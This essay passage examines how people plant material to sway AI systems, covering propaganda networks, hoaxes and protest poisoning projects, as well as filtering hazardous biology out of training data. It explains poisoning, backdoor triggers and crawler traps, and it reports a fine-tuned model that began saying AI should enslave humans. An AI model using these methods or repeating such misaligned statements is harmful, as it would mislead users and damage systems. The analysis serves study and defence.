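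More than 80% of the artists in the Glaze survey already used an older protection, such as posting pictures at low resolution or with a watermark. Low resolution is a mild form of restriction, because the artist withholds the fine detail. An imitator can use software to guess at the missing brushwork but can't recover what she never published, and better models don't weaken the protection. Low resolution doesn't hide her colours or composition, which may be most of what a client recognises.

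## Where have people changed the answers of real AI systems by planting material?

People have mostly changed the answers of working chatbots by publishing web pages for them to find when they search, which is simpler than spoiling a model during training, as artists try to do with cloaks. Russian propagandists, the Israeli government's advertising contractors and a journalist have all done this deliberately. The Chinese government seems to have changed chatbots' answers through their training data, probably without trying to.

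### Why search is the easier route

A chatbot that searches the web usually reads only a few pages for each question, so a planted page competes only with other pages about the same subject. Text planted for training has to get through the developer's filters, and it can't change answers until the developer trains and releases a new model.

Planted text is also easier to counter when a chatbot retrieves it than when the model was trained on it. The search company can lower the page's ranking, or the chatbot's developer can block the site, and the next answer may be different. To undo the effect of training on the text, the developer has to train the model further and hope the effect fades, or remove the text and train a new model.

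### Hot dogs and an invented disease

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. According to Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, this took him 20 minutes, and within about a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. He told Scientific American that his site doesn't get much traffic (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*).

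He had picked an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic showed a flat line, so the chatbots probably had no other page to find.

The hoax was also short-lived. On 25 February, a reader of security expert Bruce Schneier's blog asked the chatbot Grok about it and posted the answer under the post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Grok named Germain as the champion but added that he had made up the contest to test AI models. By then, his own reporting was online and had filled the gap in information that the fake page relied on. This is only one answer from one chatbot, which may never have repeated the claim as fact. Despite the post's title, the hoax almost certainly worked through search, since companies don't retrain their models overnight.

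A similar experiment in medicine is more worrying. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and linked it to computer screens. People who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids to ChatGPT could then get the answer that they might have it, according to Smithsonian magazine. Its article, *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, describes the signs of fakery as painfully obvious. A chatbot's answer alone doesn't show whether the chatbot found the disease by searching or learned the name in training. Either way, because the name was made up, no other material about it competed with what the team had planted. An invented phrase makes a good trigger for a backdoor for the same reason.

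### The Pravda network

The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The French government agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. The sites only copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

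Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aiming at chatbots instead, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

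NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based news network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time, gave no answer in 18% of cases, and refuted the story in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules. They also thought it had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 questions to four chatbots in two cities, four times each, for 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers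 (8%), nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, five matched very specific claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that major outlets had already debunked. None of the 34 links came from the questions about well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds whatever else exists.

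They present this as an alternative to grooming, but the two explanations overlap. Anyone who publishes 3.6 million articles will end up as the only source on many obscure subjects, even without aiming for them. Propagandists can also create a void. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes how Russian operations repeat unusual terms across fringe sites until chatbots that look up those terms pick up the story. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything. Their point about intent is fair, but users get the same wrong answer whether or not the network meant to exploit a void.

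### Why the audits disagree

Four later audits produced very different figures, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages and counted links to any Russian state-linked source. The think tank Demos, whose results appear in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Дослідження* (2026), collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda group. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest audit, which used a program to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news and collected nearly 90,000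 answers from five models.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | 34% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 Kremlin-linked claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war, in neutral and loaded wording | 18% cited a Russian state-linked source |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned group | About 17% supported the claim |
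| GDI | Claims with almost no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | Narratives the Kremlin was pushing | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

Greene and Shapiro's figure was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine, and it is the best guide to what most users see. GDI's figure shows what happens on topics with little other coverage.

GDI's 70% figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. It hadn't, but Russian state media said it had, and mainstream outlets hadn't mentioned it. Mistral answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent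 confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to treating the capture as settled, so an audit that asks each question once can easily mislead.

The wording of the question also mattered. In Maristany de las Casas's test, answers cited Russian state-linked sources 11% of the time when the question was neutral and 24% of the time when it demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the whole test went to the Pravda network.

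Results were similar across the five languages in that test, all western European, but Russian may differ. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found Russian state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English.

The audits used different questions each time, so they can't show whether the network's influence has faded. An article published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 gives one small sign that it has (UTS, 2025). Its author retried two of NewsGuard's questions, one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump and one about Ukraine banning Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both stories and linked to fact-checkers. The publicity around NewsGuard's report had presumably helped to fill those gaps.

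According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to manipulate AI with reference sites that look like Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages for Germany. The agency built at least three of the imitation Wikipedias before their hosting company blocked them.

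### Articles for Israel, and text for hire

The Israeli government pays advertising firms to influence chatbots. In September 2025 it hired Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's 2020 campaign, and his work grew into an effort to change how AI platforms portray Israel, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). His firm, Clock Tower X, runs a network of websites. Israel first paid the firm $1.5 million a month, and the latest contract is worth $6 million plus $3 million for advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

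In August 2026 Politico revealed a second effort, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. It looks like an American think tank, but the advertising firm Piro runs it on behalf of the French group Havas, which works for the Israeli government. It published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to a Guardian count cited in Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*. None names an author, and 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes them as AI-written. The website includes a file that makes its contents easier for language models to read.

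The articles reached chatbots within weeks. Ajel, a Saudi news site, reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. This shows that the chatbots' searches found the site. Showing that their answers became more favourable to Israel would require a comparison with earlier answers. Thousands of journalists write about Gaza, so the articles probably have little effect on answers to broad questions. They could matter more for narrow ones, such as how much food aid entered the territory in a particular month.

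Being exposed led the institute to change its site before anyone had measured how long the site's effect on AI answers lasted. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that the institute added a page about its funding, which says that an earlier statement that it had no outside funding "was true when it was written". Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources, and tries to make them less likely to come up again.

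Companies do the same for products. Marketers call it generative engine optimisation, and Piro advertises such a service as "AI Story Optimization". Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as presenting accurate product information clearly. It becomes planting when a company presents its own text as an independent opinion. Germain's list was a simple example, and a company can just as easily publish a ranking of the best products in its field with its own at the top. Firms that sell this service have little reason to publish how often it fails, so his test is some of the better public evidence that it works, though most products face more competition than he did.

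### Chinese state media in training data

The strongest evidence of influence through training concerns text probably written for human readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text drawn largely from Common Crawl. They looked for long passages that also appeared in newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or in a state-approved news app. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%.

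Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included such text.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of government-scripted text by continuing to pretrain Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text shifted the answers the same way, but less. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, which may be why so few articles were enough.

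Commercial models fit the same pattern. Waight and colleagues report on the paper's companion website that human judges compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Some of the difference could come from Chinese writers who sincerely support their government. But across 37 countries, models also tended to answer more favourably about a government in its own country's language if the press there was less free.

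This influence has lasted much longer than that of a planted web page. The first test of a commercial model used GPT-3.5, and Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in the models that were newest when their paper came out in 2026. Each new model is trained on much the same web. Waight and colleagues also cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove a particular influence from a trained model without making the model worse.

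Waight and colleagues believe the Chinese government's influence on AI models has been unintentional so far. The government has nevertheless created a data void on a national scale by flooding the web with its own articles and censoring critical ones, so Chinese-language training data about Chinese politics contains fewer other views. Saturation works better for a government that can also restrict competing sources.

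### Blocking bad sources or adding good ones

The EU has tried blocking as a remedy, banning the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But most of the chatbots Reporters Without Borders tested still gave users access to banned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

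Developers can also block sites when they collect training data. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 report on a multilingual model, says the model's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This keeps out the blocked sites, but copies of their material on other sites can still get in. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

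GDI tested blocking by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for only one. Yet Claude agreed with the false claim about as often in both conditions, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but blocking didn't solve the problem. Other sites may have carried the same claims. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, for instance, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

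If planted text works best on topics where little else exists, another defence is to publish reliable material on those topics in advance. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies could work with news organisations to do this, and could show warnings on searches that return few reliable sources.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) is the closest thing to a test of this. NewsGuard blocked unreliable publishers from a model's searches and, whenever a question matched a false claim in its database, gave the model an article debunking it. On 30 questions about Russian claims, ten leading chatbots repeated the claim 20% of the time, while the protected model never did.

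NewsGuard sells both databases, and the test doesn't show which of them helped. NewsGuard also compared its own system with other companies' chatbots. It should have compared one model with and without each measure. Zero failures in 30 questions is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Still, GDI blocked sites without supplying anything in their place and saw no clear improvement, while NewsGuard blocked sites and supplied replacement text, and the false answers disappeared. That is some reason to think the added text mattered.

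Adding good sources can't work by numbers alone. NewsGuard counted 207 false claims on the Pravda network, with about 18,000 articles for each. If journalists published 20 accurate articles about one of them, they would be outnumbered 900 to one. For a chatbot to retrieve equal numbers of both, its search engine would have to be 900 times as likely to pick an accurate article as a planted one. That may be achievable, since search engines favour established outlets, and many of the 18,000 are translations that an English search won't return. Defenders also have to answer only 207 claims, not each of the network's millions of articles.

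But a new false claim is the only account on the web until somebody answers it, and reporters can't visit every village that Russia says it has captured. Propagandists can also exhaust fact-checkers. Alyukov and colleagues mention a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that flooded analysts with requests to debunk claims.

Filling gaps also requires someone to decide which sources are good. According to its American filing, the purpose of the Hanover Institute's campaign is to "educate the U.S. public regarding Israel". A search engine that rewarded any group for writing about a neglected subject would also reward the institute, unless the search engine checked who was behind the articles.

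## Can protesters weaken AI by poisoning what it is trained on?

Some protesters plant material to make AI so unreliable that companies stop building it or people stop using it. A propagandist, by contrast, gains if a chatbot repeats one claim about Ukraine. The protesters have fooled AI search tools, but there is no public evidence that they have made any major model less capable.

### Poison Fountain

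The most ambitious of these projects, Poison Fountain, started in early January 2026. Its organizers write on its website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about them, that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, an anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies, but the public has only that person's word for it.

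The project supplies code with logic errors and other bugs, and asks website owners to hide links to it in their pages. Visitors never see the links, but a crawler that follows every link collects the code, which may end up in a training set. Buggy code is a sensible poison because it looks much like working code. A billing program that skips customers who joined on 31 January reads like any other billing program, whereas a page of random words would probably fail the first quality filter.

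The group's Reddit forum, r/PoisonFountain, aims to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to a blog post copied on bubbles.town. At about four characters a token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, so in less than a month it would serve as much text as Olmo 3 trained on. But developers don't train on everything their crawlers collect. If their filters discarded 99.9% of it, a year at the target rate would leave about 90 billion tokens, or 1.5% of Olmo 3's training text. Even that assumes a single developer collected the whole stream.

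There is no good public count of how many websites take part or how much poisoned data they serve. One sign of interest is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on that lets forums that run on Discourse software join in. By default, it uses robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages, so only crawlers that ignore such requests should collect them.

### A president dead of rabies

Members of another Reddit group, r/poisonai, write absurd news stories for AI systems to pick up. In one, American regulators rule that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the aim is to show how readily AI models present false information as fact. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August.

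Its best-documented success came in June. Members had posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting Donald Trump, and that Trump had died of it on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reprints a post claiming that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised Trump the bite would make him immortal. When people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, its AI feature, Search Assist, responded that he had died of rabies.

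According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, next to an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and planned further changes.

The prank almost certainly worked through search. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools, which come from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Those companies had released them before the invented deaths, so the models can't have learned the story in training. The prank therefore didn't damage them, and they would have worked as before for everyone else. Like the hot dog hoax, it also relied on a gap in coverage, because newspapers don't publish articles saying that the president hasn't died of rabies.

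Pranks like this don't need much text. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were often enough to make an AI agent repeat spam, if the agent retrieved them. Such pranks are also easy to undo, although Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, notes that Google's AI Overviews were still describing Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, an invented cat in a top hat who speaks Cantonese, in February. Wilkowski argues that these attacks expose the limits of AI systems but are hard to regard as resistance. Each affects one system or a few users until the company repairs it. Meanwhile, AI tools keep improving, and that improvement is what threatens creative workers. An effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes.

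Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group is "clearly satire" and so doesn't break the site's rules on misleading content. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, said in the same article that AI companies accept some poison on Reddit because they also get examples of how people really write.

### Mazes for crawlers

For many website owners, the more immediate complaint is that AI crawlers request so many pages that their sites slow down or fail. Some have responded with traps that keep crawlers busy.

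Nepenthes, a tool for trapping web crawlers, came out in January 2025. It generates an endless series of pages, each full of links to more generated pages, and sends them slowly to waste the crawler's time. The site's owner can also fill the pages with nonsense from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words followed the previous one in some sample text. The result looks like English for only a few words at a time.

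Its maker, known as Aaron, told Ars Technica that he wanted to fight back "even if it's not successful" (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). Nobody knows how many sites use it, partly because owners try not to reveal that they do. It can also hurt a site that uses it, since a search engine whose crawler gets trapped may drop the site from its results.

Nepenthes soon inspired Iocaine, which focuses more on feeding garbage to unwanted crawlers and less on trapping them. Its developer, Gergely Nagy, reported that it cut bot traffic to his own site by about 94%. That is one person's figure for one site, but less bot traffic is the benefit most site owners want.

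Cloudflare released a milder version, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. When it suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised crawler, it adds hidden links to AI-written pages. These pages contain accurate scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation. A human is unlikely to follow several of these links in a row, so Cloudflare can identify a visitor that does as a bot and recognise it on other sites. AI Labyrinth is a honeypot like those that defenders set for hackers, and it doesn't poison training data.

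The mazes probably do large companies little harm. Crawler developers have dealt with accidental mazes for decades, such as an online calendar with a link to the next month on every page. They commonly limit how many pages the crawler takes from one site, which also limits the harm from a deliberate maze. Any nonsense the crawler does collect then has to pass the quality filters, and Markov chain text is among the easiest kinds to recognise.

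### Why a major model is hard to spoil

Developers could be hiding damage, and poisoned data that crawlers collected in 2026 may not reach a released model until later. But general damage, unlike a backdoor, should lower test scores and annoy users, and nobody has traced such a drop to protesters' data.

Poison Fountain is easier to filter because its stream is public. Developers can download as much of it as they like and train a classifier to recognise it, much as LightShed learned to remove artists' cloaks. They can also check code in ways that don't work for prose, by running it, testing it, or asking a model to look for bugs. The organisers can change the poison, but, as with cloaks, they can't change the copies that developers have already collected.

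Poisoning is also harder when a developer removes duplicates. If every site serves the same faulty programs, the developer keeps only about one copy of each. Poison Fountain can avoid this by serving something different each time, but it then has to produce new faulty code indefinitely. If it makes that code by slightly altering real programs, near-duplicate filters like Beam's may catch the altered copies.

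Developers can also reuse older snapshots of the web, pay publishers and software companies for clean collections, or generate training examples with their own models. After pretraining, developers of coding models typically have the model attempt programming tasks and reward it when its program passes the tests. If the model has learned to write a particular bug, its programs fail those tests, and it tends to stop writing the bug.

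Faulty code that gets past all this still has to compete with correct code, just as false claims compete with true ones. If the training data contains 10,000 correct programs for some task, a protester would need more than 10,000 poisoned ones with the same bug to make the faulty version more likely, and as many again for every other task with that many correct programs. With far fewer, the bug would rarely appear, because models usually write the most likely version.

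The organisers argue that small quantities of poison can do significant damage. The best support for this is the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but a backdoor needs a distinctive trigger. If the faulty code had one, such as an odd style of comment, the model might learn to write bugs only when it saw that trigger. Few users would ever type it, so most would still get normal code.

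They also argue that regulation alone can't stop AI because the technology has already spread around the world. "What's left is weapons," the anonymous member said. But this argument applies at least as strongly to poison, which can only affect models that developers haven't trained yet. Regulators can at least order a company to withdraw a product, but neither regulation nor poison can reach the models that people have already downloaded.

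### How many people would it take?

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of groups that agree to change their own data in the same way before a company trains on it. For example, freelancers on a job platform might all put an unusual symbol in their CVs and label those CVs with the same skill. The group succeeds if the platform's classifier then assigns that skill to any CV with the symbol.

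Let α be the group's share of all the data and ξ the share of ordinary data that already contains the symbol. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly that ordinary data points to a different answer. If the company's learning method is ideal, the group's success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

The product (1 − α) × Δ × ξ is the weight of ordinary data that contradicts the group wherever the symbol appears, and dividing by α compares it with the weight of the group's own data. In the worst case for the group, Δ is 1. For a success rate of at least 90%, the group then needs a share of ξ / (0.1 + ξ):

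| Ordinary data that already has the symbol | Share the group needs for 90% success |
|---|---|
| None | Any share, however small |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| All of it | 91% |

The top row resembles a backdoor with an invented trigger, although a real model still needs enough examples to learn the link. The bottom row resembles an attempt to change a model's answers to everything. The formula gives what the group can be sure of, so a smaller group may sometimes succeed. But if nearly everyone else agrees on the right answer, the group must supply at least about half of the data to outvote them.

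Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform. Groups that contributed less than 1% of the data could control how the model classified CVs containing their symbol. Later research on a music recommendation model found a similar effect when fans each added the same little-known song to their playlists. Small groups can therefore make a model treat one rare thing differently. That could suit fans or freelancers, but Poison Fountain aims to damage the whole system.

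People can also withhold data. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated "data strikes" against film recommendation systems, in which users stop supplying ratings or delete the ones they have given. Vincent and other colleagues later listed strikes alongside poisoning as forms of "data leverage", and added a gentler option, deliberately giving data to a competitor that behaves better.

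Data strikes often have a limited effect because training data has diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the data cuts a model's errors by 10%. A strike by half of all contributors would then raise errors by 11%, but a strike by a tenth would raise them by only 1.6%. A strike by a few people who hold nearly all the data on a subject could matter much more, because the developer can't replace them. Platforms can also refuse to let users strike. When some users of the programming site Stack Overflow deleted or defaced their answers in 2024 to protest its deal with OpenAI, the site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

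### Companies and governments as saboteurs

AI companies have adopted the tactic against developers who build cheaper models by training them on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to spoil those answers. As the model writes out its reasoning, the method steers it towards plausible words that would make poor training data for a smaller model. The final answer is usually still right, but the method reduces accuracy somewhat, which also affects paying customers.

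Code from Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, which became public by accident in March 2026, apparently contained another version of this idea. According to developers who read it, one setting could add descriptions of tools that don't exist to the assistant's requests, to mislead anyone who recorded them for training. A company has a big advantage over protesters because someone who copies its model may take most of their fine-tuning data from that model, so the poison makes up a large share of the data.

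Google seems to be feeding false data to another kind of copier, the companies that collect search results to tell clients how high their websites rank. Nozzle, one of these companies, reports in *Poisoned Google SERPs* that Google has been sending them normal-looking pages with altered results since September 2026. Nozzle counted 22.6% of 29.9 million results pages as poisoned, with a peak of 43.5% on 30 September. It has a commercial interest in the complaint. It found the altered pages by comparing them with earlier results for the same search, which suggests that a patient copier can filter out much of the false data.

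Governments could do much more damage than protesters because they can get inside the laboratory. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect great powers to threaten sabotage rather than let a rival gain sole control of a vastly superior AI. Insiders might tamper with the training data or the model itself, and hackers might quietly degrade the training process, so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack power plants or data centres.

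*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the standoff between states that could sabotage each other's AI projects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Poisoned data planted by an insider bypasses the web filters that stop a protester's. But secret poisoning is an odd way to deter a rival, because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to stop, and one that finds it may retaliate. It could also leave the rival with a powerful model whose faults neither side understands.

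### Who would be harmed?

Supporters of poisoning present it as a form of protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

The salt is the better comparison, but a hotel guest tastes it at once, complains and gets a new cup, so the hotel soon bears the cost. Somebody who uses a subtly wrong program may not find out until it loses records, and may never connect the loss with the AI that wrote it. Rosa Parks acted openly and accepted arrest, while Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous. A data strike is closer to the bus boycott that followed her arrest, since protesters in both withdraw their custom and leave bystanders alone.

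Poisoning may also fail to harm the companies that protesters most dislike. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, large companies filter and review their data, while AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower data and fewer checks. The same is probably true of universities and volunteers who build open models from public web archives. Poisoned data could thus strengthen the position of the largest companies, which are better able to remove it.

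For people who share the Poison Fountain organisers' fear of machine intelligence, the worst outcome would be a model that is just as capable but less trustworthy. There is some evidence that faulty code could produce one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. That was concentrated fine-tuning, and code whose mistakes look honest seems less likely to have this effect than code that endangers the user. Still, the experiment made the model behave badly while leaving it capable, which is close to what the organisers say they fear.

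Protesters may also be taking a legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer crime, covers people who knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A website owner could answer that the crawler requested the page, perhaps despite an instruction to stay away. Courts don't seem to have settled the question. Someone who confuses crawlers to protect a small website has a much better defence than someone who joins a project whose published aim is to cause damage.

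### Keeping crawlers out instead

Blocking crawlers gives website owners a benefit they can check, because their server costs fall as soon as the requests stop. Unlike poisoning, it doesn't require getting bad data past a filter and can't harm a model's users with false information.

Crawlers can disobey robots.txt or hide from the sites they scrape. TollBit, which charges AI firms for access to websites, reported that 30% of web scrapes violate instructions in robots.txt (cited in Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026, *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*).

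Traps can expose such crawlers. A visitor that requests several hidden pages disallowed by robots.txt is almost certainly an unwanted crawler, and *Discourse Poison Fountain* notes that a site can use these requests to block it. The trap needs no poison for this, since a page of harmless text would identify the crawler just as well. Crawlers that obey robots.txt are not blocked, which gives their developers a reason to keep obeying it.

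Blocking every bot also shuts out useful ones. Tori Noble points out on Techdirt that automated access to web pages lets journalists and researchers investigate discrimination, and lets the Internet Archive preserve old copies of websites. Macpherson and Tumadóttir worry that the web will become a set of private deals that suit large AI developers and large publishers and exclude everyone else. A site owner can reduce this harm by blocking particular crawlers and limiting how fast the others may request pages, which also addresses server overload.

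## Does teaching a model false facts hide dangerous knowledge better than leaving out the true ones?

Developers can also train their own models on false material, which doesn't have to get past anyone else's filters. If a model has learned a wrong method for making a poison, someone who tricks it into answering gets a recipe that fails. The restrictive alternative is to remove the true methods from the training text. The largest experiment with both approaches found that removal worked well and that adding false documents gave no clear further benefit.

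The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can screen questions and answers, but someone with a downloaded copy can remove its safeguards, often within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, writes in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

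### Leaving the biology out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the full paper, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of documents did.
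2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether they are really about the subject.

For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged. They used both stages only on the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, and only for one of their two main filtered models. In a test collection, the word list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged belonged there. Running both stages on all the text would have added less than 1% to the computation.

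O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. They also separately scored the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. On those 868, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models got 34% and 35%, while guessing would get 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did little harm to performance on other tests. One filtered model scored a point lower than the unfiltered one on a broad test of general knowledge and slightly higher on three other tests.

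O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the subject they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid this safeguard but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

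An attack of this size took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think good training data is harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. The filtered models were also weaker than other open models of their size, so the experiment doesn't show how much a far more capable model could work out from the biology left in its training data.

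### Adding false papers

O'Brien and colleagues expected false information to make the filtered models even more resistant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways. The subtle version changed numbers, technical terms and names in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice. The gross version replaced the contents with muddled school biology, for example by describing the bacterium that causes anthrax as a kind of virus. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training.

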